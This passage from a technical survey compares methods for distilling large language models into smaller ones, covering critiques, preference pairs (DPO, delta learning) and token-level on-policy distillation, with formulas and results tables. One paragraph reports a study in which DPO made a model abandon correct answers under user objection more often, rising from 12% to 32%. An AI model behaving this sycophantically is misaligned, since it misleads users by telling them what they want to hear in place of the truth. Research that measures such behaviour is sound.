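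Including the critique reduced the gradient, which determines how strongly an example changes the parameters, by about a quarter. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that critiques make learning more efficient, but a critique that revealed the answer would have the same effect, since the student could copy it without understanding the question. They also propose measuring this reduction before training to predict which models will benefit. The measure ranks Mixtral above Llama, but Llama gained more in mathematics (5.6 points against 5.2) with a smaller reduction (14.6% against 31.0%).

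An earlier version of the paper offered a mathematical argument, a lemma that conditioning on a critique lowers the KL divergence between teacher and student. The proof used Jensen's inequality, which in fact gives the opposite direction. Let T_c and S_c be the teacher's and student's distributions over answers once both have seen critique c, and let E_c be the average over critiques. Then

KL(E_c[T_c] ‖ E_c[S_c]) ≤ E_c[KL(T_c ‖ S_c)]

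The left side is the divergence after averaging over the critiques, and the right side is the average divergence when both models are given them. Suppose that two critiques are equally likely. After the first, the teacher gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B 0.1, and after the second it does the reverse. Suppose also that the student ignores the critiques and always gives each answer 0.5. Averaged over the critiques, the teacher also gives each answer 0.5, so the left side is zero. The divergence given either critique is 0.37, so the right side is 0.37.

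On average, a critique does lower uncertainty about the refined answer. That makes the target easier to predict in training, but it doesn't show that the student will do better without the critique. The newest version, published at the ICML conference in 2026, drops the lemma instead of correcting it. It describes its theory as intuition, not formal proof, so the case for CGD depends on its test results.

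### Using critiques to find answers worth learning

Reinforcement learning can avoid this mismatch by using the critique only to find a better answer. The student then trains to write that answer from the question alone.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, the student writes several answers to each question. In the simplest form of GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, so if every answer fails, all the advantages are zero. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a 7B Qwen model trained this way still failed all four of its attempts on 29% of the training questions. When given step-by-step critiques of those failures, the model corrected itself on 55% of these questions. When told only that it was wrong, it corrected itself on 7%,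 and adding the correct final answer did not raise that figure.

Their method, Critique-GRPO, builds this kind of correction into training:

1. The student writes a group of answers, and each receives a reward and a critique.
2. If none is correct, the student revises them with the critiques in view.
3. A few of the revisions join the group, with correct ones taking priority.
4. The student trains on the original answers and the revisions together.

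For example, if four answers fail and one revision succeeds, the average reward is 0.2, so the revision has an advantage of +0.8 and each failed answer has an advantage of −0.2. With GRPO alone, the failed answers would all have had an advantage of zero. The update treats the revision as if the student had written it from the question alone. The student might rarely have written such an answer without help, so the method gives extra weight to the revision's less probable tokens.

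Zhang and colleagues also explain why a critique makes the search easier. If a solution has L steps with K options each, a student told only whether the whole solution is right may have to search through K^L combinations. If a critique identifies the first wrong step, the student can fix one step at a time, in at most about K × L attempts. With ten steps and five options each, that is 50 attempts instead of nearly ten million. The practical advantage is much smaller because real students don't guess at random and real critics make mistakes.

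The table shows averages over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO with some biases removed.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Critique fine-tuning | 34.8 | 54.2 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, told only right or wrong | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, full critiques | 47.1 | 68.3 |

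Full critiques gave the best results, but critiques that only marked the answer right or wrong kept more than two-fifths of the lead over Dr. GRPO. The extra weight on improbable tokens also matters a lot, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score under Critique-GRPO from 44.0 to 47.1. Most of that gain came from solving seven more problems on AMC23.

The method also worked on a model outside the Qwen family. It raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average across the eight reported scores from 25.3 to 34.4, while GRPO raised it to 28.4.

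GPT-4o wrote the critiques for the Llama student and for the 47.1 result with Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.8 when Llama 3.1-405B wrote the critiques instead, and 48.0 with a 7B model trained as a critic. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1 with its own critiques, almost the same as its best result, so the critic did not have to be larger than the student. These results compare versions of the same student and don't measure the gap between it and GPT-4o.

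### Critiques that predict what will happen

An agent that handles a customer's order takes many steps and may get no feedback on whether it succeeded until the end. Older actor-critic methods deal with this by training a critic to predict, as a number, how much reward will follow an action. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the critic makes this prediction in words. The actor and the critic are the same model with different prompts, so there is no larger teacher.

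The actor proposes an action. The critic writes a short summary of what is likely to happen next and uses it to critique the action. The actor then revises the action and trains to produce the revised version from the situation alone.

The critic learns from what happens after it makes a prediction. Suppose it predicts that a refund will go through, but the database rejects the order number. The model combines this rejection with a new prediction of the rest of the conversation. The critic then trains to give that combined description in place of its original prediction. It can therefore learn from a single step, without waiting for the conversation to finish.

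The results below compare this method with GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning method that uses a numerical critic. The first task is customer service for an online shop. The second is 20 Questions, in which the model has to guess a hidden object.

| Model and training | Customer service | 20 Questions | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 31% | 17.2% | 52.3% |
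| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 32% | 18.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Language Actor-Critic | 42% | 26.0% | 56.2% |
| QwQ-32B, PPO | 52% | 24.0% | 73.4% |
| QwQ-32B, GRPO | 49% | 25.6% | 71.8% |
| QwQ-32B, Natural Language Actor-Critic | 56% | 32.1% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 44% | 30.2% | 80.8% |

The method helped most on the two tasks with many steps. It helped less in mathematics, where the model takes only one action and the critic has little to predict. In customer service, the trained 7B model came close to GPT-5, and the 32B model outperformed it. But GPT-5 had no training on these tasks, and the 32B model also outperformed it when trained with PPO or GRPO, so the critiques don't fully explain the result.

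In a variant of the method, the actor proposed several actions and trained on the one the critic rated highest, instead of revising its action. The 7B model succeeded in 29% of customer-service cases with this variant, compared with 42% with revision. Revising in response to critiques was evidently more useful than relying on the critic's ratings alone.

Hong and colleagues also measured the critic's accuracy by having another model turn its critiques into probabilities of success. In customer service, these probabilities accounted for 33% of the variation in outcomes, up from 18% before the critic's training. A conventional numerical critic accounted for 41%. The written critiques were less accurate as forecasts, but they gave the actor reasons it could use to choose a better action.

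### Self-distillation from feedback

The methods so far all require someone to write a better answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, leave out this step. In their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the student answers a question and receives feedback f, such as an error message. The same model then reads the question and the feedback, and acts as its own teacher. It calculates how probable each token of the old answer is now that it knows the feedback. The advantage of token y_t is

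A_t = log [P(y_t | x, f, y_<t) / P(y_t | x, y_<t)]

In one example, the task was to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and Qwen3-8B wrote code that included n. Given the feedback "Don't include n," the model assigned a lower probability to the part of the code that made the range one number too long. If a token in that part fell in probability from 0.9 to 0.1, its advantage would be log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. Tokens that the feedback did not affect would have advantages near zero. The method applies the same calculation to other likely tokens at each position, so it can also make the correct code more probable.

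For programming problems, the feedback came from running the student's code on tests and, where possible, from one of the student's own successful attempts, with no larger model involved. This training raised Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. After 60 training steps, test results alone gave 39.9%, successful attempts alone gave 42.6%, and the two together gave 48.3%. The method relies on the model's ability to interpret the feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, and a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model did worse with it than with GRPO.

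These scores overstate what the student learned. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* that the student was tested on the same programming problems it had trained on, with only some of the checks held back. They repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing.

| Model | Change with SDPO on new problems | Change with GRPO on new problems |
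|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −9.9 | +2.6 |

On the training problems, SDPO still raised scores by 17 to 18 points on checks withheld from training. The models had learned to solve those problems but had not improved at programming in general. Training the student on the test problems also undermines the original comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, a much more general model that scored 40.5%.

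A related experiment suggests why the feedback may not carry over. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, studied a version of self-distillation in which the teacher sees a full worked solution instead of feedback. With the solution, the 8B teacher could continue from a student's mistake to a correct answer in 88.5% of attempts, compared with 63.0% without it. But when asked whether a student's work was correct so far, teachers with the solution recognised only 13% to 26% of the flawed attempts.

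Qiu and Agarwal then trained students under teachers that saw only the question. In the set-up that produced the largest gains, these students outscored those whose teachers had the solution by 15.2 points at 4B and 8.6 points at 8B. The teachers used a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers, and the students did not. Qiu and Agarwal conclude that the students had mainly learned this way of reasoning, rather than the content of the solutions.

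Self-distillation can also weaken reasoning that a model already does well. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, and saw this as a gain in efficiency because accuracy stayed high. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that in models that reason at length, token-level feedback from a better-informed copy can damage the search for a solution. Such a model often needs to try an approach, abandon it if it fails and go back, but a teacher that already has the answer has little need to do this.

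*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) points to another limitation of a teacher that only scores the student's tokens. Finding a mistake can require written reasoning, which such a teacher doesn't produce. In CGD and Critique-GRPO, the critic can work through the problem in writing before identifying the error.

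## Ranking pairs of answers against copying good ones

Rankings give a student less information than critiques, but they became popular because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) points out that this reason doesn't apply when the judge is a large language model. Ranking may even take more computation than answering, because the model has to read both answers first. A large model's rankings are therefore worth collecting only if they teach the student something that copying the model's answers does not.

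### From a preference to a loss

Most methods start from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer y to a question x has a hidden reward, r(x, y). A judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Older methods trained a separate model to predict the rewards, then used reinforcement learning to increase the student's average reward while penalizing the student's KL divergence from its starting point.

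Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. For any reward, the student that best balances reward against penalty is

P*(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here P_ref is a frozen copy of the student from before this training, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β log [P*(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains depends only on the probabilities that the two copies of the student give to the answers, so training can fit the rankings directly. The loss for one pair in direct preference optimisation (DPO) is

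L = −log σ(β log [P(y_w | x) / P_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [P(y_l | x) / P_ref(y_l | x)])

P is the student in training, y_w is the chosen answer and y_l is the rejected one.

For the earlier sum, 7 + 3 × 4, a critic might prefer an answer ending in 20 to one ending in 40. In this example, β is 0.1, and the frozen copy gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.10. Before training, the student gives the same probabilities as its frozen copy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some updates, the student's probability for the chosen answer has doubled to 0.04, and its probability for the rejected one has halved to 0.05. The number inside σ is now 0.1 × log 2 − 0.1 × log 0.5, or 0.139. Since σ(0.139) is 0.535, the loss has fallen to 0.626.

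The loss would also be 0.626 if the chosen answer's probability had halved to 0.01 while the rejected one's fell to 0.0125, an eighth of its old value. The loss depends only on how much one probability changes relative to the other. DPO can therefore lower the loss while making both answers less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other answers. That might help in this example because both answers are wrong, whereas copying the chosen answer would only teach the student to write 20.

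### When copying was enough

In early 2024, developers of open chat models commonly trained a base model to copy GPT-3.5's answers and then trained it on GPT-4's rankings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the rankings caused the gains. They used the same instructions from ShareGPT, a public collection, throughout. In the feedback pipeline, a base model, the student, first copied a teacher's answers to 10% of the instructions. For the rest, a critic compared one answer by the teacher with one by the student, and the student trained on the ranking with DPO. The controls copied a teacher's answers to all the instructions.

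GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude served as teachers, and GPT-4 and Claude also served as critics. The score was the student's win rate on AlpacaEval, which is the share of 805 instructions on which a judge preferred the student's answer to one from an older GPT-3 model.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, feedback from a stronger critic, GPT-4 or Claude, often raised the win rate by more than 10 points. But base models that only copied the critic's answers matched or beat the whole pipeline. When the same model wrote the demonstrations and ranked the pairs, the feedback stage added little or nothing.

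Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile for quality and the student's on the 40th. Training on rankings of its own answers improves the student, but it remains worse than a student trained to copy the teacher, because the pairs contain too few answers as good as the teacher's. The simulation only partly explains the real experiments, because one answer in each real pair came from the teacher.

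The researchers also swapped the training pairs of two students. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with pairs that included its own answers and 68.5% with pairs made for Llama 7B. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. Mistral scored more than 20 points higher than Llama with either set of pairs, although the two models were about the same size.

The same model acted as critic and judge in these tests. This should have helped the feedback pipeline, which trained students on that model's preferences, so the pipeline's failure to win is more surprising. In the decisive comparison, however, the judge had also written the demonstrations, and it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. The tasks were chat instructions scored by the judge's preferences, with no separate test of mathematics or code. The win rates were measured against an old GPT-3 model,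 so they do not show how far the students remained behind GPT-4.

The critic's strength can matter much less if it has been trained to rank replies. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained critics on some of the human rankings in a dataset about helpful and harmless replies, then had them rank the remaining pairs. A 1.3B student did about equally well with critics of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The smallest critic sometimes produced better students than GPT-4 did, though GPT-4 was only prompted, not trained on the rankings. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Tao and Li changed only the rankings and kept the answers fixed. A small specialist can learn which of two replies people tend to prefer even if it can't write replies good enough to copy.

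### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a pair of answers can be useful even if neither is worth copying. They hypothesize that the difference in quality, or delta, shows the student which direction to improve in, and that the student can surpass the quality of the better answer.

The simplest test counted bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 per answer on average. Training it to copy answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two instead raised the average to 81.1, with almost every word made into a heading, because the model had learned to write more headings regardless of the number in the examples. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

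The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had finished supervised fine-tuning. In the original recipe for its next stage, GPT-4o ranked answers from much larger models, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the questions but had two small models from the same family answer them, and always treated the answer from the larger of the two as better. The scores are averages over 11 tests.

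| Pairs used for training | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | various larger models | 63.0 |

The best pair of small models matched the expensive method, and all three student models outperformed both models that wrote their training data. Model size was a rough but good enough guide to answer quality. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based ranking on 80.5% of the pairs, and using those labels instead gave a score of 62.9.

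The label "weak" fits the models' average scores better than their scores in individual subjects. Qwen2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark and the student only 31.2, so the student may have improved to 42.6 just by learning from a better model. The Llama pair is a clearer case because the student already scored slightly higher than the larger Llama on GSM8K, the school math test (76.0 against 75.7), and still rose to 81.5.

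Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models. The student gained more as the difference in quality between the paired answers grew, until that difference reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale and the gain levelled off. The student got worse with two pairings, which preferred the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B and 14B models. In these pairings, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell, as in the second version of the sum above. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does harm when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

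They also prove that the idea works for logistic regression, a much simpler model that sorts points into two classes. Such a model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Training the student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves the student's direction along the difference between the teachers' directions.

Suppose the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. The cosines of their angles to the correct direction are 0.59 and 0.31, so the difference between them has a component of 0.28 in the correct direction, even if the student is already 80% accurate. The rest of the difference is the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, random errors rarely line up with the student's own, and with more than 2,000 dimensions at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student. The proof depends on the errors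 being random, but two language models from one family share much of their training, so the differences between them can be systematic.

### When copying stops helping

Geng and colleagues found that DPO with a 3B model's answers as the chosen ones improved their student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, more than copying a 72B model's answers did. The students' earlier training may explain the apparent conflict with Sharma and colleagues' 2024 result. Sharma and colleagues started from base models, which still had a lot to gain from good demonstrations, while Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already trained on answers written by people and by GPT-4o.

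The same thing happened at a larger scale in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open models. The developers had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B answer 200,000 questions and always treated the 32B model's answer as the better one. Both models reasoned at length before answering. The scores are averages over ten tests.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.1 |
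| Qwen3-32B | 83.2 |
| 7B student before this stage | 70.3 |
| After copying the 32B model's answers | 64.5 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Training the student to copy answers from a model that scored 13 points higher made the student worse. The developers suspect that these answers were poorer than the demonstrations it had already learned from. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained it to prefer the same answers over much worse ones, improved the student but closed only 20% of the gap to the 32B model.

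After DPO, the student also solved more competition problems when it had up to 32 tries at each. This suggests that DPO did more than raise its success rate on problems it could already solve occasionally. The student trained with DPO was still ahead after reinforcement learning, averaging 74.1 against 71.9 for the one trained without it, in a single run of each.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with an 8B reasoning model in *Decomposing the Delta*. DPO on pairs of answers from a 7B and a 3B model improved the 8B model's mathematics about as much as DPO that ranked correct answers from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 above incorrect ones. Training the 8B model to copy the 7B model's answers made it worse.

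Ranked pairs can be useful even when the answers differ in something other than correctness. Lee and colleagues had a 4B model write all the answers and trained the same 8B student on four kinds of pairs. Its mathematics score rose from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even with pairs that ranked a wrong answer above a correct one. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But the gains are small, and without a control set in which both answers are equally good, it is hard to rule out that training on any pairs would raise the score.

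### What else the difference carries

Two models differ in more than quality, and DPO can pick up any of these differences. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how easily style gives away which model wrote an answer. If a feature appears in a share p_w of the chosen answers and p_l of the rejected ones, someone who looks only at that feature can pick the chosen answer with accuracy

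1/2 + |p_w − p_l| / 2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models won't change this. When answers come from many models, a given style is more likely to appear in both the chosen and the rejected answers.

In one set of experiments, DPO on pairs of answers from two fixed models lowered the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT by 0.14 points, while DPO on pairs drawn from many models and ranked by a judge raised it by 4.80. Mixing answers from nine models without a judge helped three of four other student models, but much less than judged pairs did.

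Geng and colleagues had found no such disadvantage. Their Qwen2.5 pair raised the larger OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the judged data. Curci and colleagues did not repeat that study exactly, since they used pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families and mostly smaller students. Together, the results suggest that delta learning's success depends heavily on which models write the pairs.

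A student model can also pick up a trait that nobody intended to teach. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7B Olmo 3 chat model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. About half of its training pairs contrast an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model gives in 22.5 times as often.

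Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers produced 0.6%. Yet the whole dataset contained only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gave in. Copying the chosen answers caused less than half as much of an increase as DPO. As with the bold headings, DPO exaggerated a difference between the chosen and rejected answers, but this time the difference was hard to see in any single pair.

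### Distilling rewards as well as answers

Instead of training directly on pairs, a student can use them to build a reward model and then practise against it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, did this without asking the teacher to judge anything:

1. The teacher answers each question many times. If more than 70% of its most cautious attempts agree on a final answer, that answer counts as correct.
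2. The student copies the teacher's solutions that reach this answer.
3. The student writes its own solutions. A copy of the student, adapted to output a score, learns to rank its correct solutions above its wrong ones, and the teacher's correct solutions above both.
4. The student trains with reinforcement learning to earn high scores. A solution with the wrong final answer can't earn a positive score.

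The table shows results for a 3B Llama student under two teachers. GSM-Plus contains altered versions of GSM8K problems, and the student trained only on the originals. MMLU-Pro covers professional and academic subjects.

| Teacher and training | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B teacher itself | 81.0 | 68.2 | 39.9 |
| Student, copying only (steps 1–2) | 79.9 | 62.9 | 34.5 |
| Student, full method | 83.0 | 64.2 | 40.0 |
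| 70B teacher itself | 93.2 | 83.2 | 56.9 |
| Student, copying only (steps 1–2) | 80.9 | 62.2 | 42.1 |
| Student, full method | 82.6 | 63.1 | 44.5 |

With the 8B teacher, the reward stage raised the student's GSM8K score by 3.1 points, enough to pass the teacher's. The student led the teacher by only 0.14 points on MMLU-Pro and stayed behind it on GSM-Plus. The student had also trained on GSM8K problems, while the teacher answered them without such training.

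It is unclear how much of the gain came from the learned scores, because reinforcement learning also used the check on the final answer and the published comparisons don't separate the two. On GSM8K, the reward model under the 8B teacher scored only 0.68 at telling the student's right solutions from its wrong ones, where 0.5 would be chance.

With the 70B teacher, the student scored more than 10 points below its teacher on all three tests. Its GSM8K score was 82.6, almost the same as the 83.0 it reached with the 8B teacher. The untrained student scored 72.5, so training closed 124% of the gap to the 8B teacher and 49% of the gap to the 70B teacher. The student therefore beat the 8B teacher on GSM8K because that teacher was weaker. The larger teacher did help on MMLU-Pro, where the student scored 4.5 points higher than with the 8B teacher.

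## Scoring each token the small model writes

On-policy distillation (OPD) scores each token in the student's answer, while a reward model gives the whole solution one score. The teacher processes the student's answer without generating any text, and training compares the probability each model gave to each token.

### How a token gets its score

1. The student answers a question x, and the computer records the probability the student gave to each token it wrote.
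2. The teacher reads the question and the answer in a single pass and calculates the probability it would have given to each of those tokens.
3. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities becomes the token's advantage.
4. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. The student then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

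For token y_t, with P_T for the teacher and P_S for the student, the advantage is

A_t = log [P_T(y_t | x, y_<t) / P_S(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization uses the same formula, but its teacher is a copy of the student that is given extra information. Neither method requires the correct answer.

Suppose the student begins its answer to 7 + 3 × 4 with the four tokens "7 + 3 =", and the two models give these tokens the following probabilities.

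| Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.22 |
| + | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| = | 0.80 | 0.02 | −3.69 |

The last advantage is log(0.02/0.80). At that point the teacher gives "×" a probability of 0.97, but "×" gets no score because the student didn't write it. Training lowers the probability of "=", so other tokens have to gain what it loses. Song and Zheng explain that the update favours them in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. The student gives "×" 0.15, so "×" gains most of what "=" loses.

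On another attempt the student might write "×" and receive log(0.97/0.15), or +1.87. If a third token has the remaining probability (0.05 for the student and 0.01 for the teacher), the average advantage over many attempts is 0.80 × (−3.69) + 0.15 × 1.87 + 0.05 × (−1.61), or about −2.75. This is the negative of the reverse KL divergence at that position, so training on the scores reduces the divergence on average.

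Some versions compare several likely tokens at each position, or the whole vocabulary, to make the signal less noisy. Li and colleagues found that scoring only the token the student wrote worked about as well as comparing the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. Thinking Machines' version ignores a token's effect on later tokens when calculating its advantage, because including later effects brought no improvement.

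### Numbers instead of reasons

Unlike a critique, the score of −3.69 marks the mistake without giving a rule, so the student has to learn the rule from many scores across many problems. But the scores cover every token, including the correct ones, and they apply to answers the student wrote from the question alone, as it will in use. OPD therefore avoids both the format drift of critique fine-tuning and the mismatch in critique-guided distillation, where the student loses the critique after training.

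The scores measure agreement with the teacher, not correctness. If the student makes a mistake that the teacher would also have made, the mistake gets a good score. The simplest form of this scoring also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, which is one reason most experiments use a teacher and student from the same family.

Song and Zheng combine critiques and token scores in On-Policy Critique Distillation. A weak critic comments on the student's answer, and a frozen copy of the student receives the comments that pass a check. The copy's probabilities provide the token scores.

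### The Qwen3 result and its replication

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* provides the best-known evidence for on-policy distillation (OPD). GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. The middle column shows the share of AIME'24 problems that the student solved at least once in 64 tries.

| Training | AIME'24 | AIME'24, 64 tries | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying teachers' outputs | 55.0 | 90.0 | 55.6 |
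| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 61.3 |
| Copying, then OPD | 74.4 | 93.3 | 63.3 |

OPD beat reinforcement learning by 6.8 points on AIME'24 but by only 2 points on the science questions. With 64 tries per problem, the student solved one more problem out of 30 after OPD and no more after reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement came from more reliably solving problems it could already solve sometimes.

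Thinking Machines set out to replicate this result. Their student, Qwen3-8B-Base, first learned to copy the reasoning model QwQ-32B's answers to 400,000 prompts, and reached 60% on AIME'24. About 150 steps of OPD then raised its score to 70%, using much less compute than reinforcement learning. They estimate that copying alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%.

The post names Qwen3-32B as the teacher, but according to a note, the experiment used Qwen3-8B because it worked slightly better. Because the teacher was the same size as the student, the result is weak evidence about learning from a larger model. Larger models did contribute indirectly, since the student had copied a 32B model's answers and Alibaba's researchers had distilled Qwen3-8B from larger teachers. But given a well-trained 8B teacher, using the 32B one brought no further benefit.

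### Compatible ways of reasoning

Li and colleagues investigated why a stronger teacher sometimes fails. They propose two conditions for success, the first being that teacher and student reason in compatible ways. To measure this, they list each model's 16 most likely next tokens at each position in the student's answer and calculate the share that appears on both lists, called the overlap ratio. If 12 of the 16 match, the ratio at that position is 75%.

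In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained separately under two 4B teachers with broadly similar test scores. One was the finished Qwen3-4B model, used without long reasoning, and the other was the 4B base model after GRPO, with no other training. The GRPO teacher's way of reasoning should therefore have stayed closer to that of a base-model student. That teacher had a higher overlap ratio with the student at the start and produced the better student. The two ratios later converged, but the difference in the students' scores remained.

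Compatibility may not be the whole explanation, because the GRPO teacher had already trained on DAPO-Math-17K, the problems the researchers used for distillation. In another of their experiments, the student learned more from this teacher with those problems than with new ones, so the teacher probably had an advantage here too. The overlap ratio was nevertheless lower with the familiar problems, so a higher ratio doesn't always mean better teaching.

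The ratio helps show what OPD changes. In a successful run it rose from about 72% to 91%, while in a failed run it barely changed. The shared tokens accounted for 97% to 99% of each model's probability. Training on them alone worked nearly as well as training on all 16 of the student's likeliest tokens, but training on tokens that appeared on only one list worked much less well. OPD seems mainly to change the balance among options that both models already consider likely.

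A student can also be brought closer to its teacher before OPD begins. When the 1.7B student was first trained to copy 200,000 answers from the finished 4B model, it started OPD with a higher overlap ratio and ended with better scores. However, it had also received far more training data than the student trained with OPD alone. With another pair of models, wording the prompts as they were in the teacher's training raised the gap recovery rate from roughly 80% to 85%.

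### Knowledge that is new to the student

The second condition is that the teacher has learned something the student has not. Li and colleagues tested this with R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B, two models that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The table shows how well different teachers worked.

| Student | Teacher | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | little or none |
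| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B after reinforcement learning (Skywork-OR1-Math-7B) | substantial |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B after reinforcement learning (JustRL-1.5B) | over 80% of the gap recovered |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | limited |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning in mathematics | substantial |

A 1.5B teacher with extra training worked better than a 7B teacher without it, even though the 7B model scored slightly higher. Li and colleagues conclude that a small model may learn little from a larger one produced by the same training process, because both have already learned from the same material.

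They then reversed one of these experiments. JustRL-1.5B, the version improved by reinforcement learning, became the student, and its own earlier version, R1-Distill-1.5B, became the teacher. As expected, the student lost almost exactly what it had gained from reinforcement learning. They repeated this with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher. Although this model scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell to about the same level as with the first teacher, along a nearly identical path.

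The two teachers had almost the same effect on this student, which suggests that the 7B model's extra parameters did not make its token scores more useful. The student picked up the style of reasoning that both teachers had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and it lost what reinforcement learning had added. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to what it can teach by scoring tokens.

R1-Distill-7B solves many more problems than R1-Distill-1.5B when it writes its own answers. That advantage may not carry over to scoring another model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra parameters are useless.

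A lack of new knowledge does not easily explain one of the researchers' own results. R1-Distill-7B failed to improve R1-Distill-1.5B, yet its average scores separated the student's correct answers from its wrong ones about as well as the successful teacher's did (0.75 against 0.73, where 0.5 is chance). The scores contained useful information, but the student failed to learn from it. Li and colleagues suspect that the scores pulled the student's parameters in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they did not test this. They also inferred what counted as new knowledge from each teacher's training history instead of measuring it, and they tested only in mathematics.

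Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, found an even clearer failure of a strong teacher. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base under four teachers, two with 1.7B parameters and two with 4B. The strongest, a 4B model trained with GRPO, was the worst teacher, and its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. The 1.7B model trained with GRPO was the best. In Li and colleagues' study, a GRPO-trained 4B teacher worked well with the same student. Li and colleagues' teacher came directly from the 4B base model, while Wang and colleagues' came from the finished Qwen3-4B, so its reasoning may have been further from the student's. The two studies also trained on different problems.

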